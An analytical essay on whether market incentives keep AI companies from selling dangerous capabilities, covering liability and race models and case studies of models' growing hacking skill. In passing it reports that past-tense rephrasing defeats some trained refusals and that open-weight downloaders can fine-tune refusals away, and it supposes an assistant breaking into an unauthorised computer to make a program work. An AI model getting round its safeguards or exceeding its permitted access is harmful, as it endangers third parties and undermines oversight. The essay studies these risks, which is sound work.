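# Do commercial incentives limit the dangerous capabilities of AI products?

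## What would it mean for the market to limit what AI products can do?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general-purpose AI models, which write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. They sell access by subscription or by the amount of use. Some of a model's abilities, called dangerous capabilities, could cause severe harm if a customer misused them or if the system ran out of control. Examples include building working cyberattacks and helping an untrained person make a biological weapon.

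So far, the law only partly keeps dangerous capabilities out of products. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. So it matters a good deal what companies would do for purely commercial reasons.

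One view is that commercial incentives would lead companies to limit what their products can do. Customers avoid products that hurt them. People who suffer harm can sue, because companies bear liability, the legal duty to pay for harm that their products or conduct have caused. Companies also face brand risk, since one whose product features in a disaster can expect to lose revenue, staff and political goodwill. On this view, a company that foresees all three will keep its products below a dangerous level of ability without any law requiring it. A capability limit is the level of ability or access beyond which a seller does not let its product go. It is a commercial limit if the seller keeps it because keeping it is more profitable than dropping it.

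The claim that commercial limits on AI capabilities exist is separate from the claim that they are low enough to prevent harm, and people often argue only about the first. A company may well have a point past which a more capable product would lose it money, but that point may be far beyond the level at which third parties start to get hurt.

### The claim and its best-known statement

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the standard argument from the economics of product safety. If buyers know how safe a product is and prefer safe ones, they will refuse a dangerous product or pay less for it, and the seller will also lose reputation and face litigation. If markets worked well and both sides had perfect information about the expected harm, companies would spend the socially optimal amount on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield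 do not think AI meets these conditions, but the argument explains why so many people expect the market to help.

AI executives apply the same idea to sales, arguing that customers want safe products. Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Fortune, 2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, found "synergies" between safety work and products that businesses like, and that Salesforce's customers in finance and health care pushed Salesforce towards Anthropic because they thought its model more secure. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, says in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" TIME's *Inside Anthropic* (2024) describes the company's hope that its way of competing will set off a "race to the top" on safety among its rivals. The essay *Why AI safety should be for profit*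 argues that lawsuits, fines, nervous investors and the need to keep staff influence companies more than ethics does.

Business buyers mostly take safety to mean that a model follows instructions, does not invent facts and does not leak their secrets. A model could do all of that and still be very good at breaking into computers.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, has applied a version of this argument to fears of AI escaping human control. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, answered a half-joking post in which LeCun likened a dangerous AI to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no off switch, the product of a string of stupid engineering mistakes. In 2023, in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, LeCun said that at worst nobody would find a way to make such systems safe and "we won't deploy them." One commenter there replied that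 the real disagreement was about how much warning a company would get, and how reliably a firm like Meta would then stop.

The clearest recent statement of this idea is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argue that AI will spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, and that people will remain in charge of it. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying tasks for AI and supervising the results. They think market forces will drive that change because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense."

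People apply the sentence more broadly than its wording supports. It concerns firms that use AI and suffer from its mistakes, and it does not cover a dangerous capability that works perfectly. For example, a program that finds security holes without false alarms is not error prone, and a criminal using it would also want it to be well controlled.

Narayanan and Kapoor also list exceptions. They leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. They accept that an arms race could break the usual pattern if the competitive benefits of AI are great enough. A firm might also be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would not make up for the harm it caused. Their example is an AI agent that runs almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. An obscure company might also lose control of an agent that copies itself,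 which they consider speculative. Even for ordinary accidents, they say only that the market will provide enough incentive for prevention "in many cases", with regulation to fill the gaps.

### The case that the market fails

Bengio and colleagues see the same incentives as a problem. Companies have less reason to pay for safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and much of the harm from AI falls on third parties. If someone uses an image generator to make fake intimate pictures of a real person, the harm falls on the victim rather than on the user or the developer. Economists call harm to people who neither made nor bought a product an externality. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a competitor that does not. Liability may not correct these incentives, because responsibility is spread among the developer of the model, the firm that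 built an application on it, the firm that deployed the application and the user.

The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, and cite American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. They say those races ended when regulation made companies bear the costs. They contrast self-driving cars, where the more careful firms have so far done better, with social media, where the market did not align revenue with the public good. One difference they give is that anyone can see when a car has crashed, while researchers still dispute what a recommendation algorithm does to its users. In both accounts, then, a great deal depends on whether people can trace a harm to a product.

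Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from being early to market, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have together made those companies bear the cost of their failures. If that is right, the safety record of ordinary products is weak evidence of what a market does on its own, because most of that record comes from markets with substantial regulation and liability law.

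The Financial Times column *AI companies are just companies* (2026) argues that corporations pay for externalities only when forced to, and that investors will push out any chief executive who is too cautious. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) objects that the most aggressive companies set the pace, whatever the careful ones do. Its example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. The company took it down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people kept using it. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point about older industries. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, yet both companies are still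 very large. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) responds directly to the "business sense" sentence, arguing that laboratories in a race may accept errors for speed, and that a model that almost never fails could still be dangerous because a single failure might be enough.

These examples show that a company can survive a scandal, but the claim is about what companies build next, and a scandal could still affect that.

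### Three ways to keep an ability from customers

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant, a model that writes and repairs software. The assistant has to find a security hole before it can repair it, and a model that can find holes in its user's program can also find them in a stranger's. This skill is dual-use, meaning it has both ordinary and harmful uses. A company worried about it has three quite different options, and news reports tend to describe all of them as "limiting" the model.

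A developer can try to leave the ability out by removing material about attacks from the training data, in the hope that the model never learns the skill. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering kept models from learning about biological threats, and Kahn reports that Anthropic screens papers on potentially dangerous viruses out of its training data. This looks harder with a coding assistant, because a model that understands programs well is already some way towards finding their weaknesses.

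A developer can build an ability into a model and add a safeguard, which is a measure that stops the model from using that ability. The developer might train the model to refuse requests that look like attacks, or run a separate filter that reads requests and answers and blocks the bad ones. The model still has the ability, and users find ways around safeguards. Bengio and colleagues note that putting a harmful request into the past tense has defeated some trained refusals.

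A company can also build the model without selling it to the general public. It may keep the model for its own engineers (internal deployment) or offer it only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked (vetted access). Under vetted access, some security firms could buy the stronger assistant while the general public gets a weaker one. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, according to Bengio and colleagues, but ordinary product schedules can explain such a gap as easily as caution can.

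The differences matter most once a model leaves the company's computers. What a model has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, a very long list of numbers. Most large sellers keep the weights on their own machines and let customers send requests over the internet, which allows the seller to place a filter between the customer and the model. Releasing open weights means publishing the list, so that anyone can download the model, run it and change it. Someone who downloads the coding assistant can leave out the filter. They can also weaken its refusals through fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. If the developer never built the skill in, the downloader has to train the model in it, which may take much more data, money and expertise.

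Refusing some requests, leaving an ability out of a product, and withholding a finished model also differ in what they cost the seller. Refusals may turn away only a few customers, while the rest keep paying to use the ability for ordinary work. Leaving the ability out makes the product worse for everyone who wanted it for honest work, and withholding the model gives up its sales. A company that blocks some requests has therefore shown much less willingness to give up revenue than one that shelves a model, though the ability still exists in both cases.

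### Who gets hurt

The commercial incentives also depend on who suffers the harm, and the same coding assistant can cause three kinds.

An AI product can harm its buyer, for instance by deleting the customer's database. The claim that the market limits AI products is strongest here, because the customer notices, complains, cancels the contract and perhaps sues. But the customer also has to be able to judge the risk before buying, and Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, whose safety no passenger can assess directly.

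An AI product can harm a third party through misuse. Suppose a criminal pays for an AI assistant and uses it to find a hole in a hospital's network and break in. The buyer is satisfied. The hospital was never a customer, so it can't stop buying the product, and its loss affects the seller only if a court, a regulator or a newspaper holds the seller responsible. Askell and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, which governments can use to suppress political speech. If companies are not liable for such uses, safeguards may cost more than they bring in, which is why Microsoft asked for regulation. Honest buyers won't necessarily push for safeguards, since a safeguard that blocks criminals will sometimes block them too.

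Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on the market to make sellers prevent misuse. They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or for fraud, so controls inside the model will be either too strict or too easy to evade. They would put the main defences in email filters, software repair and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. In a 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that attackers, unlike businesses, do not have to wait for slow organisational change, and that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson accepts their view of the labour market but thinks the cyber and biological risks may justify government restrictions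 on what companies can sell.

Finally, the system can cause an accident. The assistant might break into a computer it has no permission to enter because it was told to make a failing program work. Such an accident may hurt the buyer, strangers or both. Strangers get some protection when the same fault also endangers the buyer. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the people in the car, so a driver who insists on good brakes protects both.

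The market's protection against accidents weakens as the possible damage grows. A company cannot lose more than it has, so it has no more financial reason to prevent a disaster that costs ten times its value than one that just bankrupts it. Buyers learn about risk largely by watching products fail, which is too late if the first failure is irreversible.

### What would count as evidence

Good evidence that the market limits AI products would be a company that could legally build and sell a dangerous capability, had customers willing to pay for it, and still held back. The evidence would be stronger if several companies with different founders and politics stopped at about the same level, and stronger still if their limits changed with financial incentives, such as by tightening after a lost contract or a large court award. Evidence against the claim would include companies dropping a limit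 as soon as a rival sells the capability, limits that appear only where the law requires them, and limits that every company keeps but that are set too high to rule out dangerous capabilities.

A company's motives are hard to see from outside. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists reputation, regulation, usefulness to the product, and leaders' own values as reasons a company might do safety research. Any of these could also explain a limit on capabilities. A company may hold back because it expects a law or wants to stay on good terms with a government. Or it may not know how to build the capability yet, in which case the apparent limit will disappear with the next model.

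Ethical and commercial motives are especially hard to separate because each can look like the other. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, the interviewer put to Dario Amodei the cynic's view that his company's mission was all marketing. Ethical motives can just as easily be mistaken for commercial ones, since an executive who cares about safety has reason to tell investors that it is profitable. Askell and colleagues think that motives other than profit nearly always push companies towards more caution. If so, companies today show more restraint than the market alone would produce, and the best evidence of the market's own effect will come from companies whose leaders profess no particular worry about AI.

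When companies limit what a product can do, that may be little evidence that commercial incentives made them do it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Fear of scandal would explain this, but so would conscience or the expectation of regulation. The safeguards also cost the companies fairly little revenue, because hardly any paying customer wants help with a biological weapon, although some biologists will have been wrongly refused. By contrast, software companies will pay for a model that can find security holes, so a seller who gave up that ability would lose real revenue.

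## When does it pay a company to hold a dangerous capability back?

Suppose a company has built a dangerous capability and has to decide whether to sell it. A sale brings extra profit. It also creates some chance of a disaster, and if the disaster happens the company will pay for part of the damage and its brand will suffer. A company that cares only about money will drop its limit and sell when:

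*extra profit > (probability of harm × size of the harm × share of the harm the company pays) + expected brand loss*

The right-hand side is the company's expected private loss. Society's expected loss is the probability of harm times the total harm, whoever bears it.

In an example with invented numbers, selling a dangerous capability would bring a company $200 million in extra profit, with an expected brand loss of $50 million. The sale would also have a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, so society's expected loss would be $1 billion regardless of how much the company had to pay. If the company had to pay for 5% of the harm, its expected payment would be $50 million and its total expected loss $100 million, so it would sell. If it had to pay for 20%, the expected payment would be $200 million and the total expected loss $250 million, so it would hold the capability back. The company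 would break even on the sale if it had to pay for 15% of the harm.

Selling the product may still be worth a $1 billion expected loss, since customers may get far more out of the capability than they pay for it. In this example, a sale is worth the risk to society if customers gain more than $800 million on top of the company's $200 million. But the company that pays 5% of the loss sells even if customers gain less than that.

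The company's decision also depends on its own estimate of the probability, which may be wrong. An expected brand loss of $50 million at a 1% chance means a loss of $5 billion if the disaster happens, so the company paying 20% would lose $25 billion in all. If its engineers put the chance at 0.5%, the expected loss is $125 million and the company sells after all. Askell and colleagues warn about such overconfidence, because even experts find it hard to predict how neural networks will fail.

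Often the company can also sell the ability with a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of disaster. It would be worth $500 million to society but only $50 million to the company paying 5%, which will reject the safeguard if it costs more. For the company paying 20%, the safeguard cuts the expected loss to $125 million, so selling the ability becomes profitable if the safeguard costs less than $75 million. A cheap safeguard can therefore lead the company to sell an ability it would otherwise have held back, leaving a 0.5% chance of disaster.

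### What buyers know

Askell and colleagues name three main sources of pressure on companies to make safe products: market forces, liability law and regulation. Liability raises the share of the harm that the company pays for. Regulation can add a fine to the expected loss, or forbid the sale. Market forces affect the loss from damage to the company's brand. They also reduce the extra profit from selling the capability, because buyers who know that a product may hurt them will pay less for it.

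Suppose, for example, that buyers would bear $15 billion of the $100 billion, without compensation. Buyers who know that the chance is 1% will pay $150 million less for the product in total. That cuts the extra profit to $50 million, so even the company paying 5% holds the capability back. Buyers who think the chance is 0.1% will pay only $15 million less, and the company will sell.

Informed buyers can penalize a company for harm, as a court would, by paying less for a dangerous product, but only for the part of the harm that falls on them. If all $100 billion of harm fell on strangers, even perfectly informed buyers would have no selfish reason to pay less. Askell and colleagues add that future generations can't punish a company at all.

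Regulators also have limited information. If they cannot measure how risky a system is, they may set rules that are too strict or too loose, and AI companies can often avoid those rules by moving to another country. Askell and colleagues also consider a hypothetical sudden leap in progress that puts one company a decade ahead of everyone else in cyberattack and defence. Customers and courts mostly react after harm has occurred, and by then the company might already have used its lead to undermine competitors.

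### A rival who will sell it anyway

Now suppose the company has a rival of the same size that can offer the same capability. Of the $200 million, suppose $80 million is business that a lone seller would take from the other company and $120 million is new spending. Suppose also that the danger comes from criminals who need only one such product, so the chance of disaster stays at 1% whether one company sells or both do. If both sell and a disaster happens, the criminals are equally likely to have used either company's product. Each company would pay for 20% of any harm done with its own product.

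If the rival sells and the company does not, the company loses $80 million of existing business. If it sells too, it keeps that business and gains half of the new spending, $60 million. Selling therefore brings in $140 million more than holding back, which exceeds the company's expected private loss of $125 million, so it sells. That loss has halved from $250 million because half the time the criminals will have used the rival's product.

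| Who sells | Company's expected gain or loss | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the company | $200m − $250m = −$50m | $1bn |
| Only the rival | −$80m | $1bn |
| Both | $60m − $125m = −$65m | $1bn |

If each company expects the other to hold back, both do, because a company that sold alone would lose $50 million. If each expects the other to sell, both sell, because each would lose $65 million by selling and $80 million by holding back alone. Both would prefer that neither sells. Once one company is selling, the other gives up money by holding back and makes no one safer. The share of the harm it must bear before holding back pays also rises from 15% to 23%.

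This result depends heavily on the assumption that criminals need only one product. If the danger is instead that each company's model might cause an accident of its own, a second seller adds a second 1% chance of disaster. The company's expected loss from selling then stays at $250 million against a gain of $140 million, so it holds back even though the rival sells. A rival's sales are therefore a much weaker reason to sell when the danger is accidents than when it is misuse.

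Askell and colleagues describe competition over AI safety as a collective action problem. A company that spends less on safety moves faster and improves its expected place in the race. Its rivals fall back and cut their own safety spending to catch up. In the worst case, this continues until winning is worth almost nothing. The argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, such as customers who find it hard to switch. Askell and colleagues accept that AI may not offer one, because companies that come second can copy the leader's research and wait to see what regulators do.

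There is a little evidence on how much rivalry matters in practice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many firms the most obvious threat to survival is probably falling behind competitors, because large liability losses are rare and uncertain. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led to less safe development, but the race was short and simplified, the risk fell only on the player who took it, and the main findings came from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not registered in advance.

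### When the disaster would also hit the sellers

In the usual externality, all the harm falls on people outside the company. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this with a catastrophe that harms every competitor equally, such as the loss of control over a very capable system. In that case, a company has a selfish reason to be careful, even if nobody could sue it.

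In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when that reason is strong enough to slow two profit-maximising companies without any law. In their model, each company chooses at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research improves at a fixed rate. Once the leading company's capabilities get ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. Until a disaster happens, a company's profits rise with its own capabilities and fall with its rival's, so each is tempted to push ahead.

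If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because a company does better by pausing until safety research catches up. In between, either outcome can happen, much as in the table above. Faster safety research and more patient companies both make restraint more likely. Secrecy makes it less likely, because a company that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This matters for AI because companies use models internally before they release them.

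*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the pressure to race in a model of three labs. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. If one rule bound all three labs, they would accept another month of delay if it lowered cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by at least 0.25 percentage points. A lab deciding for itself would require a reduction of 8.3 points. About 0.5 points of that gap arise because each lab counts only its own third of the risk, and 7.5 because delay makes a rival more likely to win the prize.

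In Gan's baseline, the racing labs reach the end of the dangerous period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, against 69 months and 6% under the common rule. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest to make labs race at the assumed speed, so these figures are not forecasts. The gap in catastrophe risk has two causes, the contest between labs and their failure to count the full risk of their own research. Each makes the other worse, so the share due to each depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap if it is done first, but only 39% if the labs already count that full risk.

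The result is still striking because the calculation includes only the labs' own losses, yet they race towards their own destruction. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) finds a related gap among investors in AI capacity. Each investor accounts for a shared loss when valuing an investment but takes its probability as given, even though their combined investments help determine it.

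### Safety spending by model providers and their customers

Many businesses pay a provider for access to an AI model instead of training their own, and both sides can spend money on making the result safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out how much each side would spend if it cared only about profit.

Tsoy's example is a group of competing travel agencies that use one provider's model as a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot might give a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency would suffer for it. More safety training makes such accidents rarer. The companies move in this order:

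1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. The provider bargains with each agency separately over the access fee.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to do.
4. The agencies compete by choosing how much to sell.

Each company maximises its own profit at every step, given what has already happened. The provider's profit is its fees minus what it spends on running the AI model and on safety. An agency's profit is its sales minus production costs, accident costs, the access fee and its own safety spending. The provider bears no accident costs in the main model, so its only reason to care about safety is that agencies will pay more for a safer AI model.

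An agency's cost for each unit it sells is *a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β*. Here *n* is the provider's safety training and *k* the agency's own, both measured in examples, and *b* is the accident cost that training can reduce. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's examples because they are less relevant to travel, and *β* sets how quickly training reduces the accident cost. Each agency's best response is to top up the provider's safety training until the total reaches the agency's target.

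Each agency generally aims for more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can win customers from the others, which is a gain to the agency but not to the industry. In Tsoy's formulas, a cut in one agency's costs raises its own profit *(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)* times as much as it raises the industry's, where *m* is the number of agencies and *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. With five agencies and *γ* at 0.5, the ratio is about 2.3. If *β* is 1, each agency then aims for about 1.5 times the safety training that would be best for industry profit. With these numbers, the best level for the agencies, their customers and the provider together is slightly higher still.

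Competition for rivals' business rewards safety in Tsoy's model, because an accident costs the agency money and there is no prize for being first. In Gan's model, the same competition drives a race that rewards speed. When rival providers are added to Tsoy's model, the agencies bargain fees down, but safety spending stays the same.

The provider may still spend too little. Its training helps every agency, but it pays for that training before the bargaining starts and then gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a provider charges by subscription and gets half of the gain in each negotiation. If *ρ* is 0.5 and the agencies are still adding to the chatbot's safety, the provider does a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. The agencies would together gain from paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone. They make up the difference, so the customer gets an equally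 safe chatbot at a higher total cost. If the provider trains so much that the agencies add nothing, the final level of safety depends on the provider alone.

This result is encouraging for ordinary errors but has very little bearing on dangerous capabilities, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. The model covers frequent, fairly cheap accidents that grow in number with use and become rarer as companies collect more safety data, but companies can't collect data on a disaster that has never happened. The incentive also depends on the agency losing something when an accident happens. If somebody used the travel chatbot to help write malware and attacked a hospital, the agency might lose almost nothing.

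*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a similar chain but finds that a weak safety rule can make the product less safe. A general-purpose developer first brings a model to some level of safety, then a specialist adapts it and can add more. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. In the paper's simplest example, each company adds 0.25, for a total of 0.50. If a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49, the developer can do less, knowing that the law will make the specialist fill the gap, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

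That drop is tiny, but a weaker rule can cause a larger one. With revenue split equally, the paper's formulas imply that a minimum of 0.40 leads the developer to spend nothing, while the specialist does all the work and stops at 0.40. Rules for both companies avoid this. Requiring 0.5 from the developer and 1.0 from the finished product doubles safety and raises each company's profit from 0.1875 to 0.25. Each would have invested more if it could have trusted the other to do the same, so a company may have a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

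Tsoy finds no such backfiring, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and lack of direct competition between specialists. The specialists also react differently. In the example from Laufer and colleagues, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, so when the developer cuts back, the product gets worse unless a rule stops it. Tsoy's agencies make up any shortfall themselves, so a minimum below their target changes nothing. Which model fits a real market depends on whether the businesses that buy AI can and will do what the provider left undone. A travel agency can probably teach a chatbot its cancellation policy, but it is much less likely to have the staff to find and remove a model's ability to break into computers.

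Both models also assume that somebody in the chain makes more money when the product is safer. If the victims are strangers who can't make anyone pay, that reward may be close to zero. In both models, if the reward is zero and there is no rule, neither the provider nor its customers spend anything on extra safety.

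## Can useful AI be sold without the dangerous abilities?

Customers influence what a company builds by what they will pay for and by what they fear. A company loses almost nothing by dropping a dangerous capability that hardly anyone wants. But if the capability comes with something customers pay for, demand for that can make the capability stronger, even though very few customers asked for it.

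The best evidence comes from cybersecurity, because developers publish scores for both coding and hacking, and one developer has measured the effect of removing hacking material from training.

### Hacking skill and coding skill

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at breaking into software that the company withheld it from general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme giving selected defenders access to the model, attributes its hacking ability to its coding and reasoning skills. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete, working attack the next morning.

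The system card from Anthropic, a technical report on the model, compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model at the time:

| Test | Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 80.8% | 93.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Make harder fixes across several files | 53.4% | 77.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Carry out work at a command line | 65.4% | 82% |
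| CyberGym | Reproduce known security flaws from a description | 67% | 83% |

The CyberGym score rose by 16 points, about as much as the coding scores, but the ability to build attacks increased far more. Anthropic had asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues re-ran the experiment as a benchmark, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The benchmark left out some of Firefox's outer defences, so attacking a real user would have taken further steps.

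One likely reason for the jump is that an exploit is a series of steps that all have to work. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes a ten-step exploit 0.6% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds 35% of the time. So as a company steadily improves its coding model, the model's hacking skill may go from useless to serious within one release.

Selling the coding skill without the hacking skill is difficult because the same improvements that help a model patch flaws also help it exploit them, as Carlini and colleagues point out. Many honest customers also want the security skill itself. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reports that about 100 security leaders asked the US government to reverse its ban on Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, because the ban deprived defenders of a tool.

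### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported a similar pattern in August 2026. Its release page for the open-weight model *GLM-5.3* lists "Emergent Cyber Capability" among the improvements. As Z.ai expanded post-training, in which a developer trains an existing base model on tasks, the model's hacking skill grew faster than the company expected. The word "emergent" slightly overstates the surprise, because Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Z.ai had not planned for the model to become so good at exploiting those flaws.

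For Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, exploitation was also the greater worry with Mythos Preview. The distinction matters commercially, because a coding customer needs a model that finds and fixes flaws but may have little use for a finished attack. Z.ai's scores suggest that coding skill is tied much more closely to finding flaws than to exploiting them:

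| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding) | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 67.5 | 72.7 |
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.6 |
| ExploitGym (exploits completed in six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 70 | 293 |

GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a point of one another on Terminal-Bench and within five points on CyberGym. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol completed about four times as many exploits as Kimi K3. Small differences in coding skill may account for some of that gap, since they compound over long chains of steps. But they can't explain why GLM-5.3, whose coding scores were slightly lower than Kimi K3's, completed nearly twice as many exploits.

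British and American government institutes also found Kimi K3 weak at exploits. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on about 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, or training on another model's answers, as a possible cause. If safeguards made the other model refuse requests for attacks, its answers would have taught Kimi K3 a great deal about coding but much less about hacking.

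### Moonshot's attempt to remove the skill

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes Kimi K3, released an upgrade called Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw the model's hacking skill rise with more post-training. The company traced the increase to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both for the open-weight release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

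Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The upgrade would have added 57 points with the security material, and it still added about five-sixths of that without it.

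The 9.5-point fall somewhat understates the effect of the removal, because the score was already close to its maximum. The share of tasks that the model failed in all three attempts doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If every task were equally hard, the chance of success on a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%. But attackers can usually try again, so the score after three attempts is probably the better measure of the danger.

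The removal also came late. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, and Kimi K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. Filtering from the start might have removed more of the skill. But much of what remained probably came from general practice at writing and running programs, which no company selling a coding model will remove.

Moonshot's comparison covers only hacking, so it is hard to judge how much coding skill the model lost. The loss can't have been ruinous, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had tried something similar earlier in the year with Claude Opus 4.7. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it had experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" cyber capabilities during training, and The Decoder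 reported that the same model made large gains in other work. A developer can apparently reduce hacking skill and still sell a good model, at least if the reduction is modest.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." That is a narrower aim than making the model harmless, and the limit it sets rises whenever another developer releases a stronger model. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, so criminals already had a better open model for hacking than Moonshot's K3.1 Pro.

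The motive is uncertain too. China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools about a week before the release. Moonshot must have started the training earlier, but it may have expected the rules.

### Biology

The knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon is narrower than the knowledge used in hacking. It covers how to obtain, alter, grow and spread particular pathogens, and a model doesn't need any of it to repair software or answer customers' emails. A developer can therefore remove papers on dangerous viruses from the training data, as Anthropic does, without making the model worse for most of the people who pay for it.

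There is still plenty of demand for general skill in biology. On LAB-Bench FigQA, which tests whether a model can interpret figures from biology papers, Mythos Preview scored 79.7% without tools and Opus 4.6 scored 58.5%. Drug developers will pay for that kind of progress. A model that reasons well about experiments might also work out some of what a filter removed, much as a good programmer can work out how to attack a program. If so, filtering biology papers will be less effective as models improve.

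How much a company loses by filtering also depends on its customers. It loses very little if it sells mostly to software firms, but if it sells to vaccine developers, filtering removes part of what they want from the product.

### Autonomy

Many customers pay for autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. Autonomy is dangerous because an AI can take many steps based on a mistake or a harmful instruction before anyone notices.

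The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that the market would favour AI that acts on its own. Some people had hoped to make AI safe by building only "tools", which give advice and leave the acting to humans. Branwen's economic objection was that a person who has to approve every step is slow and expensive, so firms that remove that person will outcompete firms that don't. His technical objection was that a system that learns to choose its own actions, such as what to look up or which experiment to run next, will become more capable, and so will be better even at giving advice.

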